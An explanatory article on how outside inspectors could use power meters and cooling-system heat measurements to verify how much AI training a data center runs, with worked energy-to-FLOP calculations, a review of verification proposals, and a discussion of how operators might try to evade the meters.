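# Inferring AI training activity from data-center power and cooling measurements

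## What could power and heat meters tell an outside inspector?

Power-based verification of AI computing uses electrical and thermal measurements to check, from outside the machines, how a data center has used its chips. The idea comes from research on arms control for artificial intelligence. States might agree to forbid training runs above a certain size, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that make up AI computation. The owner of a large data center would declare the site and describe the work it does. An inspector would then have to confirm the description, probably without reading the site's code or copying its models, since both are trade secrets and may be state secrets. Power use is harder to hide, because every operation on a chip takes electricity, and nearly all of it ends up as heat that the building has to remove.

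No such treaty is in force. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight published proposals. Four include measuring devices outside the chips to check activity at known sites, and five include power monitoring to find hidden sites. Below, the verifier is the outside party that checks compliance, the operator runs the data center and controls its software, and declared work is the computation the operator has told the verifier about.

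*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) applies the arms-control distinction between completeness and correctness to AI. Completeness means that the verifier knows of every relevant chip, and correctness means that the known chips do what the operator declared. Meters at a declared site mainly help check correctness, which involves determining both how much computation ran and what kind it was. A site that answered chatbot queries at full load for a month could receive nearly the same electricity bill as one that spent the month training a new model. The bill therefore helps a verifier estimate the amount of computation, but identifying the kind requires a different instrument that records how the power draw changes from moment to moment.

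### Who proposed it

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, framed the problem in the way later work adopted, but did not propose measuring power. In Shavit's scheme, software built into each chip saves occasional snapshots of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and governments track chips through the supply chain. Shavit estimated that catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere among ten million chips would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or about 232 inspectors handling a thousand chips each. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell those jobs from training, so some chips would have to stay outside the logging system.

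In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) include energy monitoring among ten methods they survey. They class it among national technical means, the arms-control term for methods a state can use without the other side's consent, and suggest either obtaining grid data through espionage or placing devices that measure activity on the grid. A state could then use the energy that reaches a data center to estimate the amount of computation in FLOP. They add that such coarse readings may reveal only large violations. As a precedent, they cite economic research that compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption.

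In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered distinguishing training from other jobs by power draw and similar outside measurements, with no access to code. They judged this "likely difficult" against a state that wants to cheat, because the state might be able to disguise the work without giving up much. They were more hopeful about a variant in which an inspector reads the code once, confirms that the chips are doing permitted work, and records their power draw at the same time. The inspector then compares new readings with the recording and asks to see the code again only if the two diverge. They rated the feasibility of this variant as high, with less than two years of development, though they did not know how stable such recordings would remain.

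*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives power meters their largest role. It describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, analogue sensors, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Power meters are among the analogue sensors, which record physical quantities such as power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. In that layer, trusted computers re-run random pieces of the declared work to confirm that it happened as described, and the sensors help to establish whether the confirmed work accounts for nearly everything the chips did.

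Baker and colleagues offer three ways to do this accounting:

- The verifier counts the hours during which chips were active and compares them with the hours that the declared work would need if it ran efficiently.
- The verifier estimates the number of operations from the energy used and compares it with the number that the declared work requires.
- The verifier checks that the pattern of power draw over time matches the pattern expected from the declared work.

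The first two methods address how much computation chips perform, and the third addresses what kind. All three infer a chip's behaviour from outside, which introduces error. Baker and colleagues accept that the methods therefore suit only agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared computation.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI* lists tamper-detecting power meters among the devices that inspectors could add to existing hardware, but notes that such devices cannot confirm internal information about the computation. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, considers many verification tools together and concludes that rules on data-center computation are not verifiable today but could be after about five years of serious effort.

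These are desk studies; Baker and colleagues, for example, drew on a literature review and 18 expert interviews. Direct tests against an operator with something to hide date mostly from 2026 and are small. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, took measurements on Nvidia A100 chips and concluded that power readings alone only weakly constrain the amount of hidden computation. Results on identifying the kind of computation are more encouraging. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a whole facility, while Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a single chip and tested the comparison that Scher and Thiergart had suggested.

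### What the chips do during training

An accelerator is a chip specialised for AI arithmetic, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) such as Nvidia's H100. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs without changing the parameters. Both use the same basic arithmetic, which is why Scher and Thiergart consider them hard to tell apart at the chip level. They differ in the sequence of operations and in how closely the chips must coordinate.

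A training run repeats one step over and over. In the forward pass, the accelerators feed a batch of data X through the model with its current parameters W and calculate a loss L, a number that measures how far the output is from what it should be. In the backward pass, they work back through the model to find the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each parameter:

g = ∇L(W, X)

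Each accelerator, or group of accelerators, has usually processed different data and so holds a different gradient. During synchronisation they exchange and combine these results. The update then changes the parameters:

W(new) = W(old) + u(g)

Here u is the update rule. The simplest version moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Most practical versions also use earlier gradients.

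Shavit describes large runs as using hundreds or thousands of accelerators, which repeat the same training step thousands or millions of times over weeks or months. Each step ends only when the slowest chip has finished. The arithmetic units are busy during the forward and backward passes and do much less during synchronisation, so the accelerators' power draw rises and falls together, about once a second. The rate at which the steps repeat is called the training cadence.

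Inference also has phases. A chip first processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the answer piece by piece, which depends more on memory speed. But nothing synchronizes these phases across the whole site, because requests arrive whenever users send them and separate groups of chips can serve separate users without exchanging gradients.

### Where a meter can sit

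Electricity reaches a data center through a high-voltage feed from the grid. Transformers lower the voltage, and distribution equipment divides the supply among rows of cabinets, called racks. Each rack holds servers, and each server typically holds several accelerators. Power supplies convert the current into the form the chips need.

A meter on the grid feed records the combined electricity use of accelerators, ordinary processors, network equipment, cooling and lighting, plus conversion losses. Baker and colleagues think a few standard electricity meters could cover a whole site. But one accelerator accounts for little of the reading, about a ten-thousandth at a 10-megawatt site, since Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100 chips. To isolate the accelerators' energy use, the verifier must also estimate and subtract everything else, and each estimate adds error.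 Operators summarise the building's overhead in a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE).

Meters placed closer to the chips pick up less unrelated equipment. A meter on a row of racks excludes the central cooling plant and measures that row separately from the rest of the building, which helps if different rows do different jobs. A meter on a rack narrows the reading to a few servers. Baker and colleagues suggest metering the power distribution unit that supplies each server, as one way to count the hours its chips were active. Even that reading includes the server's processors, memory and fans.

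A probe clamped around the cable that feeds one accelerator gives the most detail but is the hardest to deploy widely. Kimpson measured an Nvidia H200 this way with a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changing current without electrical contact. According to Baker and colleagues, precise power measurement of individual accelerators may require changing the server itself to put a device between each chip and its power supply. One sensor for every data-center AI chip would mean making and installing millions of devices. One per rack would require far fewer, but with larger errors.

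Meters farther from the chip also miss more of the fast changes in power, because power supplies and any energy storage along the way smooth them out. A distant meter may still register a large synchronised run, because when M chips rise and fall in step, their combined swing grows in proportion to M, while independent fluctuations partly cancel and grow only with the square root of M. For 10,000 equal loads, the combined swing is 10,000 times that of a single load if they are synchronised, but only 100 times if they are independent.

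An inspector can also use sensors on the cooling system to estimate how much energy the machines released as heat. Baker and colleagues propose using heat and cooling measurements to check the electrical reading, because a power meter misses electricity from a hidden cable or an unmetered backup generator. Temperatures respond much more slowly than current, so this evidence is mostly useful for estimating the amount of computation.

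### How often a meter must take a reading

Utilities commonly bill large customers from energy readings taken every 15 minutes. These readings capture total energy use, because the meter counts continuously. But if a training run takes one step per second, each reading combines about 900 steps into a single number.

The size of the loss is easy to work out. Kimpson and colleagues, in their facility study, treat each reading as the average power over a window of τ seconds. Averaging multiplies a regular swing of frequency f, in cycles per second or hertz (Hz), by

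|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

A meter that averages power over a tenth of a second records 98% of the height of a 1 Hz swing, and one that averages over half a second records 64%. Averaging over exactly one second removes the swing entirely, because every reading covers one full rise and fall. Averaging over 15 minutes leaves less than 0.04% of any swing near 1 Hz.

Analysts look for a repeating pattern by converting the record into a frequency spectrum, which shows the strength of each regular wave that makes up the readings. A training run that completes nine steps every ten seconds produces a narrow peak at 0.9 Hz, while irregular activity spreads over a broad range. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, inference fluctuated more strongly than training within the frequency range of interest, but its contrast between peak and background was about a tenth of training's. A longer record can separate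 closer frequencies. A record of T seconds can separate frequencies about 1/T Hz apart, so five minutes of readings give a resolution of about 0.003 Hz.

A meter needs more than two readings per cycle to identify a frequency correctly, so one that takes s readings a second can do this only for frequencies below s/2. Faster variations can show up in the record at a lower frequency, an error called aliasing. Suppose a meter takes one instantaneous reading a second while the power rises and falls at 0.9 Hz. Each reading falls a tenth of a cycle earlier in the cycle than the one before, so the record shows a slow wave at 0.1 Hz, or one cycle every ten seconds.

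Kimpson and colleagues expect a meter suitable for racks or whole facilities to take around ten readings a second, which is more than enough to capture a cadence near 1 Hz. In their simulations, two readings a second were enough to detect training if each was averaged over half a second or less. At that rate, a cadence above 1 Hz appears at a false, lower frequency, but still as a narrow peak.

Gargiulo and Kulp, whose experiment Kimpson and colleagues cite, used a probe on a single GPU to sample its supply current about ten million times a second, a million times faster than the facility meter. Kimpson's probe took 199,808 samples a second, so it could record frequencies up to about 100,000 Hz. It had no filter to remove faster signals before sampling, so some of them appeared in the recording as lower frequencies. During training, these stray signals added at most 0.32% to the variance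 in the recorded range, but on an idle chip they could be up to 13 times as large as the genuine signal.

A 15-minute billing meter is better for measuring energy use than Kimpson's faster coil. The coil responds only to changes in current, and the set-up did not measure voltage, so it could not measure the energy that the chip used.

### Whose meter it is

Accelerators already contain power sensors. Operators' software can read them about once a second, along with figures such as memory use and utilisation (the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a job achieves). These readings are easy to collect and are taken on the chips doing the work. But they reach the verifier through software the operator controls, and an operator willing to break an agreement may also be willing to alter a log. Security features in the chip could sign the readings to prove that nobody has changed them. Shavit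 warns, though, that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat such protections, and the operator has that access.

A meter that belongs to the verifier removes this dependence. In their experiment, Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier owns the probe and that the operator controls all the software on the chip but cannot touch the probe. They point out that a verifier could clamp a meter onto an input cable in an existing data center and secure it against tampering, without changing the chips.

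An inspector who owns the meter can trust its readings, but the operator still decides what the chips do and so can alter the power draw itself. In the tests Kimpson reviews, detection of training stayed high against most attempts at disguise but fell sharply against some. The inspector also has to know that all the electricity passes through the meter, so Baker and colleagues combine meters with tamper-evident enclosures, cameras, and physical inspections for hidden cables and generators.

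The operator also has reason to distrust the meters, since a sensor inside a data center could be used for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, openly published design, and that operators take apart a random sample of the devices to look for hidden functions. The meters would have no internet connection, and inspectors would read the logs on site under the operator's supervision, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

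## How much computation does a given amount of electricity pay for?

A verifier with a trustworthy meter knows how many joules entered a building over some period. Two divisions turn that reading into a number of arithmetic operations:

C = E / (PUE × e)

Here C is the computation in FLOP, E is the metered energy in joules, and e is the IT energy per operation, in joules used by servers and network equipment per FLOP. Dividing by PUE removes the energy that went into cooling, lighting and conversion losses, and dividing by e converts the rest into operations. The meter measures only E, which heat measurements can help to confirm. PUE and e have to come from datasheets, benchmarks, tests on similar machines or the operator's declaration.

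### The two conversion factors

PUE is the whole building's energy divided by the energy of its IT equipment, so it cannot fall below 1. At a PUE of 1.2, five-sixths of the electricity reaches the computers. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements, gives a sense of the range of PUEs. Google averaged 1.09 across its sites in 2025, while the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average of 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 MW. A verifier who did not know which figure applied could misjudge the amount of computation by about a third.

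Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators, but these are peak values for a site at full capacity. Sites need more cooling on hot days, so the yearly average is usually somewhat lower, and the average is the right figure for an energy reading that covers months. A verifier can also avoid assuming a value by putting a second meter on the supply to the racks.

Energy per operation is harder to pin down. Suppose that one accelerator, together with its share of the other IT equipment, draws P watts, which is P joules every second. Its peak arithmetic rate is F FLOP per second, and its utilisation, as a share of that peak, is u. It then performs F × u operations in each second, so

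e = P / (F × u)

The chip's power rating alone is too low a value for P. Epoch AI estimates that in a data center full of Nvidia GB200 systems running at peak, the GPUs use about 41% of the electricity, other server parts about 22%, IT equipment outside the servers about 9%, and cooling, lighting and losses the rest.

Benchmarks normally report model FLOP utilisation, which counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires. A run that recalculates intermediate results to save memory performs additional operations. Kimpson and colleagues point out in their study of A100 chips that every operation the hardware executes uses energy, whether or not the model needed it. An agreement would therefore have to state whether it limits only the operations the model requires or all the operations the hardware executes.

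### A worked example: 100 MW for 90 days

A hypothetical site of Nvidia H100s draws 100 MW for 90 days, with a PUE of 1.2, 1.4 kW of IT power per chip and 40% utilisation.

Nvidia lists the H100's peak rate as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second (TFLOP/s) for BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. That figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip saves work by skipping zeros. Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs do not use sparsity. Without it, the peak rate is half as high, listed as 989 TFLOP/s in *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a specification page from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis.

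Other estimates also support the power figure. An H100 draws up to 700 W. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies chip power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, and Epoch's data-center model adds 14% for IT equipment outside the servers. Together, these give 1.45 kW per H100. SemiAnalysis estimates 1.37 kW, including a share of the cooling. Patel and Nishball (2025) note in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that Meta reached 41% utilisation when it trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 H100s.

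The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Ninety days are 7.776 million seconds, so the meter records 7.78 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 216 gigawatt-hours (GWh).
2. Dividing by 1.2 leaves 6.48 × 10¹⁴ joules for the IT equipment.
3. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs 3.96 × 10¹⁴ operations a second while it and its supporting equipment use 1,400 joules. Each operation therefore costs about 3.54 × 10⁻¹² joules, or 3.54 picojoules (pJ).
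4. Dividing 6.48 × 10¹⁴ joules by 3.54 pJ gives about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The same assumptions imply a site with about 59,500 H100s, a number that the verifier can compare with the operator's declared inventory.

The energy per operation can be checked against Patel and Nishball's estimate that training GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on H100s in BF16 takes 3.63 joules of utility electricity per token (a word or part of a word). By a common rule of thumb, training such a model takes six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. That makes about 1.05 × 10¹² FLOP per token, so the estimate works out to 3.5 pJ per FLOP at the building's meter. The formula also gives 3.5 pJ with the 54% utilisation from their benchmark and a PUE of 1.35, SemiAnalysis's figure for a typical rented data center. The match supports the method more than the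 inputs, because Patel and Nishball also estimated the cluster's power rather than metering it.

Servers may draw less power than their rating. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Latif and colleagues in which an H100 server rated at 10.2 kW peaked at 8.4 kW during training. If all the IT equipment drew the same fraction of its rated power, the energy in the example would be enough for about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A verifier who relied on rated power would therefore underestimate the computation by nearly a fifth, and could miss a breach of an upper limit.

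### How utilisation, number format and chip change the answer

Software can change utilisation a great deal on the same hardware. Patel and Nishball report Nvidia benchmarks in which 128 H100s trained the GPT-3 model with successive versions of Nvidia's software. Utilisation in BF16 rose from 34% to 54% between January and December 2024. If power per chip stayed at 1.4 kW, that improvement would raise the estimate in the example from 1.6 to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Utilisation also depends on the type of run. Meta's utilisation on Llama 3 405B fell from 41% to 38% in a later phase with much longer texts, because the chips had to exchange more data.

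Number formats with fewer bits let a chip do more operations per second. The H100's peak doubles to 1,979 TFLOP/s in FP8, an 8-bit format, and the energy per operation would halve at equal utilisation. In practice the gain is smaller, because the benchmark runs in FP8 reached only 39.5% utilisation by December 2024. Patel and Nishball put the energy per token at 2.46 joules in FP8, about a third less than in BF16. Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit formats, so an estimate of computation that assumes BF16 may be much too low.

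Newer chips widen the range further. Nvidia's GB300 system holds 72 GPUs in one rack, and Supermicro's datasheet *SuperCluster GB300 NVL72* (2026) lists the rack's operating power as 132 to 140 kW. At 140 kW, plus 14% for other IT equipment, that is about 2.2 kW per GPU. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists peak rates per GPU of 2,500 TFLOP/s in BF16, 5,000 in FP8 and 15,000 in a 4-bit format. Its successor, Rubin, is now in full production, and Nvidia describes a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kW per GPU.

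The table applies the worked example to all three chips: 100 MW for 90 days, a PUE of 1.2 and 40% utilisation throughout.

| Chip | Number format | IT power per GPU (kW) | Peak rate (TFLOP/s) | Energy per FLOP (pJ) | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 1.4 | 989 | 3.5 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| H100 | 8-bit | 1.4 | 1,979 | 1.8 | 3.7 × 10²⁶ |
| GB300 | 16-bit | 2.2 | 2,500 | 2.2 | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |
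| GB300 | 8-bit | 2.2 | 5,000 | 1.1 | 5.9 × 10²⁶ |
| GB300 | 4-bit | 2.2 | 15,000 | 0.37 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Rubin | 16-bit | 2.5 | 4,000 | 1.6 | 4.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Rubin | 8-bit | 2.5 | 17,500 | 0.36 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 2.5 | 35,000 | 0.18 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |

Nvidia does not specify whether its 100 MW figure includes cooling. The table treats it as IT power. If it covers the whole site, the Rubin totals rise by a fifth. The 4-bit rows are probably too high, since the H100 benchmarks suggest that utilisation drops as the number format gets narrower.

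Even without the 4-bit rows, the same amount of electricity could correspond to totals of computation that differ tenfold, and much of that difference comes from the number format. Moving from 16 to 8 bits doubles the peak rate of an H100 or GB300 but raises Rubin's more than fourfold. An inspector can count chips and identify their model by looking at them, but the number format is set in software and can't be inferred from total energy. The verifier therefore needs a declaration of the format and a way to check it.

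### Compute thresholds in law

Several laws use the amount of training computation to decide which AI models need closer attention. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, as Kimpson and colleagues recount, Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The government issued the order in 2023 and revoked it in 2025. California's SB 53 also defines frontier models by the number of operations in their training. These rules rely on developers to report their own totals, which would not be enough for an agreement between rival states.

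The H100 site in the worked example would need about five days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and 49 days to reach 10²⁶. The largest sites are much faster. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the data center of that name in Memphis, Tennessee, has 946 MW of IT power. That figure excludes cooling, so the calculation needs no PUE. At 3.54 pJ per operation, the site would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten hours and 10²⁶ in a little over four days.

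Colossus 2 uses newer chips than the H100. Epoch AI puts its peak at 2.2 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second, so at 40% utilisation the site would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 32 hours. Company filings that Epoch AI cites mention roughly 440,000 GB200 and GB300 processors, which implies 2.15 kW of IT power per processor, close to the 2.2 kW in the table.

These times assume that the whole site works on one model, but three companies use Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Colossus 2 second, behind a 1,037 MW site in New Carlisle. The list's figures are capacities, and about 80% of them should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI reports that average consumption at such sites is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. The laws set their limits per model, but a meter records the total for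 a site. That total may include many training runs and a lot of inference, or only part of a run that spans several sites.

An agreement could not simply replace a FLOP limit with a fixed energy limit. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 98 GWh of IT energy on H100s in BF16, but only about 10 GWh on Rubin chips in FP8, if both run at 40% utilisation. An energy limit set for H100s in BF16 would therefore allow about ten times as much computation on Rubin chips in FP8.

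### Why energy per operation is not a constant

Even for a known chip, e is an average over whatever the chip happened to be doing. Kimpson and colleagues start from a standard model of chip power, which in simplified notation is

P = P₀ + r × R

where R is the number of operations per second and P₀ is the power that the machine draws regardless of how much it computes. The remaining quantity, r, is the extra energy that each operation adds. Dividing by R gives the energy per operation:

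e = r + P₀ / R

The second term accounts for part of the effect of utilisation. A busy machine spreads its fixed power over more operations, so each one uses less energy. The earlier comparison between 34% and 54% utilisation somewhat overstates the change, because chips that do more arithmetic also draw more power.

The extra energy r also varies. Chips compute by switching transistors, and each switch charges or discharges a tiny amount of electrical capacitance. Per operation, this costs

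r = a × k × V²

with a the fraction of the circuitry that switches, k the capacitance involved in one operation, and V the supply voltage. Clock speed does not appear, because a faster clock raises the number of operations and the switching power in the same proportion. It matters only indirectly, in that chips usually need a higher voltage to run faster.

To find out how far r can vary, Kimpson and colleagues had an A100, the predecessor of the H100, multiply large matrices, the main operation in AI. They ran 60 combinations of five number formats, two locations for the data and six kinds of input numbers, and read the energy from the chip's own counter. By changing one factor at a time, they could separate the effects:

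- The number format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. An 8-bit integer format was cheapest and a 32-bit format most expensive, since wider numbers need more circuitry.
- The numbers being multiplied changed it by a factor of 1.88. Multiplying zeros switches few transistors, while some patterns of digits switch a great many.
- The location of the data, either held in the chip's cache or streamed through it, changed it by a factor of only 1.04.

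They assumed a factor of about 1.5 for voltage, because voltages on modern chips vary by about 10% in either direction and (1.1/0.9)² is about 1.5. They could not measure the effect because the computing cluster did not let them set the clock speed, which stayed within 3% throughout.

Across all 60 combinations, energy use ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ per operation, a 25-fold range that is close to the 26.5 obtained by multiplying the three measured factors. Few developers would train a large model at the high end of this range, because the A100's peak speed in the 32-bit format is a sixteenth of its peak in 16-bit formats. Within one 16-bit format, energy use ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation, so a verifier who has confirmed the format still faces a twofold uncertainty on this chip, before any change in voltage. These 16-bit values are lower than the 3.54 pJ in the H100 example mainly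 because they cover only the chip and were measured while it multiplied matrices continuously.

The small effect of data location is specific to large matrix multiplications, in which the chip uses each number many times after fetching it. Fetching from main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching from on-chip memory, so Kimpson and colleagues expect location to matter much more for jobs that depend on memory speed, such as generating text. A verifier who used the training rate to convert a chatbot site's electricity into FLOP would probably overestimate the computation.

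For a more realistic test, the researchers also converted one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small open language model, to 8-bit integers and ran it on real text. Each additional operation used 2.54 or 3.21 pJ, depending on how much of the work consisted of 16-bit attention calculations, which relate words to one another. When the chip only multiplied 8-bit zeros, each additional operation used 0.53 pJ. Energy figures from bare matrix multiplication can therefore be several times too low for a working model. Kimpson and colleagues use these ranges to calculate how much undeclared computation an energy reading could miss.

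Differences between individual chips were small by comparison. On three more A100s, the highest and lowest energy figures agreed to within 2–3%, which suggests that a verifier could measure a declared job on one A100 and apply the result to others running at the same clock and voltage. The results are much less likely to transfer to another generation, because the relative speeds of number formats can change. The 8-bit integer format has twice the peak rate of 16-bit formats on the A100, but Nvidia lists it at one-fifteenth of the 16-bit rate on the GB300.

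### Estimating FLOP from known training runs

A verifier could calibrate e, rather than derive it from physics, by running training jobs of known size and recording how much energy they use. One experiment tested this on a workstation with two Nvidia V100s, the generation before the A100. The experimenter acted as a verifier who could read signals from the system but not see the code.

The estimator used three signals: the power of each GPU, read twice a second from its built-in sensor; the share of time in which its memory interface was active; and the amount of data that the two GPUs exchanged over their direct link. It combined them as

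FLOP = (E_net − E_mem − E_link − P_fixed × t) / e_cal

The estimator starts with E_net, the energy above the idle level, and subtracts the energy for moving data to and from memory (E_mem) and between the GPUs (E_link), along with a fixed overhead (P_fixed) for each of the job's t seconds. The remainder should be the energy used for arithmetic. Dividing it by e_cal, the energy per operation from the calibration runs, gives the number of FLOP.

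The test jobs trained transformers, the usual design for language models, on random data. They covered 88 combinations of model size, text length, batch size and other settings, all in a 16-bit format. The experimenter ran each combination ten times. Every job kept both GPUs active at least 80% of the time, as a developer paying for expensive chips would want. A software library calculated the true number of operations from the sizes of the matrices, so it counted the operations that the model required and may not have included every operation that the hardware executed. In each of 200 rounds, the experimenter fitted the estimator to a random two-thirds of the combinations and tested it on the rest.

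With all three signals, the simple formula had a median error of 15.1% of the true count. Leaving out the memory and link signals lowered the error to 12.9%. A small neural network that used features of all three signals and the length of the job lowered it further, to 10.4%. When the experimenter deliberately altered the training jobs to mislead the estimator, the most effective approach raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% below the true count.

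The 12.9% result is the most useful for a verifier with only a power meter, because it needed no readings of memory or network activity. But the test conditions were favourable. The power readings came from the GPUs' own sensors instead of a verifier's meter and left out the rest of the server. All the jobs were training runs in a single number format, on the same two GPUs that had supplied the calibration data. The same person designed the estimator and the attempts to mislead it. At a large data center, a verifier would have to calibrate on the same model of chip as the operator uses, then add the uncertainty in PUE, the power of other equipment and the number format.

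## What does measuring the heat add?

All these estimates start from metered electricity, so they miss any supply that bypasses the meter. Measuring heat can reveal such a supply. Energy is conserved, so if a site gives off clearly more heat over several hours than its metered electricity can explain, it must be getting power from somewhere else.

Private power supplies are increasingly common at large AI sites. According to *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026), Colossus 2 in Memphis draws power from a dedicated gas plant about 1.5 km away, in Mississippi. A verifier who metered only a grid connection would miss that plant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a similar problem at the first Colossus site, where aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although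 the company had been offered permits for only 15.

### Heat in a liquid loop

Heat is easiest to measure where a liquid carries it away. The verifier needs the flow of the liquid and its temperature before and after it passes through the equipment:

Q = m × c × ΔT

Here Q is the heat removed each second, in watts, and m is the flow in kilograms per second. The specific heat c is the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree, about 4,186 joules for water. The temperature rise ΔT is in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius.

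If a site releases 100 MW into water that warms by 10 K, the flow must be 100,000,000 / (4,186 × 10), or about 2,400 kg a second. An error of 0.1 K in the temperature rise shifts the result by 1%, or 1 MW, and so does an error of 1% in the flow. If the two errors are independent, they combine to about 1.4%, or 1.4 MW, which is enough to run about 1,000 H100s at the 1.4 kW per chip assumed earlier.

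Records from Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, show some of the practical difficulties of measuring heat. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) models Frontier's cooling system using a year of readings taken every ten minutes. A mixture of glycol and water collects heat from the computer cabinets and passes it to a loop of pure water, which passes it to a third loop that runs to the cooling towers. The pure-water loop is the better place to measure because glycol lowers the specific heat by an amount that depends on the mixture. Frontier's records describe the mixture only as a 50% solution, without specifying whether by weight or by volume.

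Inspectors also have to measure the flow continuously. Frontier's pumps ran at fixed settings that moved about 200 kg of water a second in winter and 350–400 kg in summer. 15 MW of heat warms the water by about 18 K at 200 kg a second, but by less than 10 K at 375 kg a second. An inspector who read only the thermometers might conclude that the computer was doing about half as much work in summer. A 0.1 K error in the measured temperature rise also changes the heat estimate by nearly twice as much at the higher flow.

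Jadhav and Liu had to discard about a tenth of the year's readings because of sensor faults, maintenance shutdowns and physically impossible values, such as cooling water recorded as colder on its return than when it went in. Such gaps are a nuisance in an energy study, but a verifier would also have to ask whether the operator had caused them.

Measured heat may not match electrical power exactly, even in a carefully instrumented system. *From Facility to Application Sensor Data* (2019) reports measurements on a computing cluster designed to send all its heat into water. Liquid cooled every component, including the power supplies and network switches, and insulation around the racks kept heat out of the room. The heat measured in the water came to only about 90% of the electrical power. The study does not explain the gap, but the gap did not grow when the incoming water was warmer, which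 suggests that little heat was escaping into the room.

A verifier therefore could not expect heat and electricity to match, even on the first day. It would be better to measure their ratio while inspectors are confident that they know every power supply, then watch for changes. Suppose the normal ratio at a 100 MW site is 0.90 and the operator connects a hidden 5 MW supply. The heat in the water rises from 90 to 94.5 MW while the meter still reads 100 MW. The ratio is now 0.945, which would look normal to a verifier who had not measured it earlier.

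The balance also has to cover a long enough period, because the coolant stores heat as it warms up. If a loop holds 1,000 tonnes of water and warms by 5 K, it absorbs about 21 billion joules, which is the heat a 100 MW site gives off in three and a half minutes. That would cause an error of about 6% in a one-hour balance but only 0.2% in a one-day balance.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses heat in this way at research reactors, which can produce plutonium. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes a monitor that measures water flow and temperature in a reactor's primary cooling loop, calculates the energy produced and checks it against the operator's declared power level. The IAEA's *Verifying the Research* adds that inspectors can estimate plutonium production from these measurements and use the estimate to decide how often to visit. Heat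 can also be used to measure a data center's energy use, but the amount of computation per joule depends on the chip, the number format and the software. A reactor's heat is more directly tied to plutonium production because both come from the same nuclear reactions.

### Air, chillers and evaporating water

According to Vercellino and colleagues, advanced AI facilities typically use either full liquid cooling or a mixture of liquid and air. In a mixed system, a sensor on the liquid loop misses the heat that fans blow out of the servers.

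The same formula works for air, but air is much harder to measure. A kilogram of air absorbs only about a quarter as much heat per degree as a kilogram of water. Removing 100 MW of heat with a 10 K temperature rise takes about 10,000 kg of air a second, or more than 8,000 cubic metres. That air moves through many openings at uneven speeds and temperatures, so a few sensors cannot sample it well. Many air-cooled halls pass their heat to a water loop before it leaves the building, and a verifier can measure the water there instead.

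The heat reading depends on which side of the chillers the verifier measures. A chiller, like a refrigerator, uses electricity to move heat from cold water to the warmer air outside, and that electricity also becomes heat. If it moves five units of heat for each unit of electricity, 100 MW from the data hall becomes 120 MW at the outdoor unit. The verifier should compare that larger figure with the electricity used by the computers and chillers together. Chillers also need more electricity on hot days, so the outdoor figure can rise while the computers' work stays the same. Measuring the cold-water loop indoors excludes the chillers' own heat and gives a figure close to the IT power without assuming a PUE.

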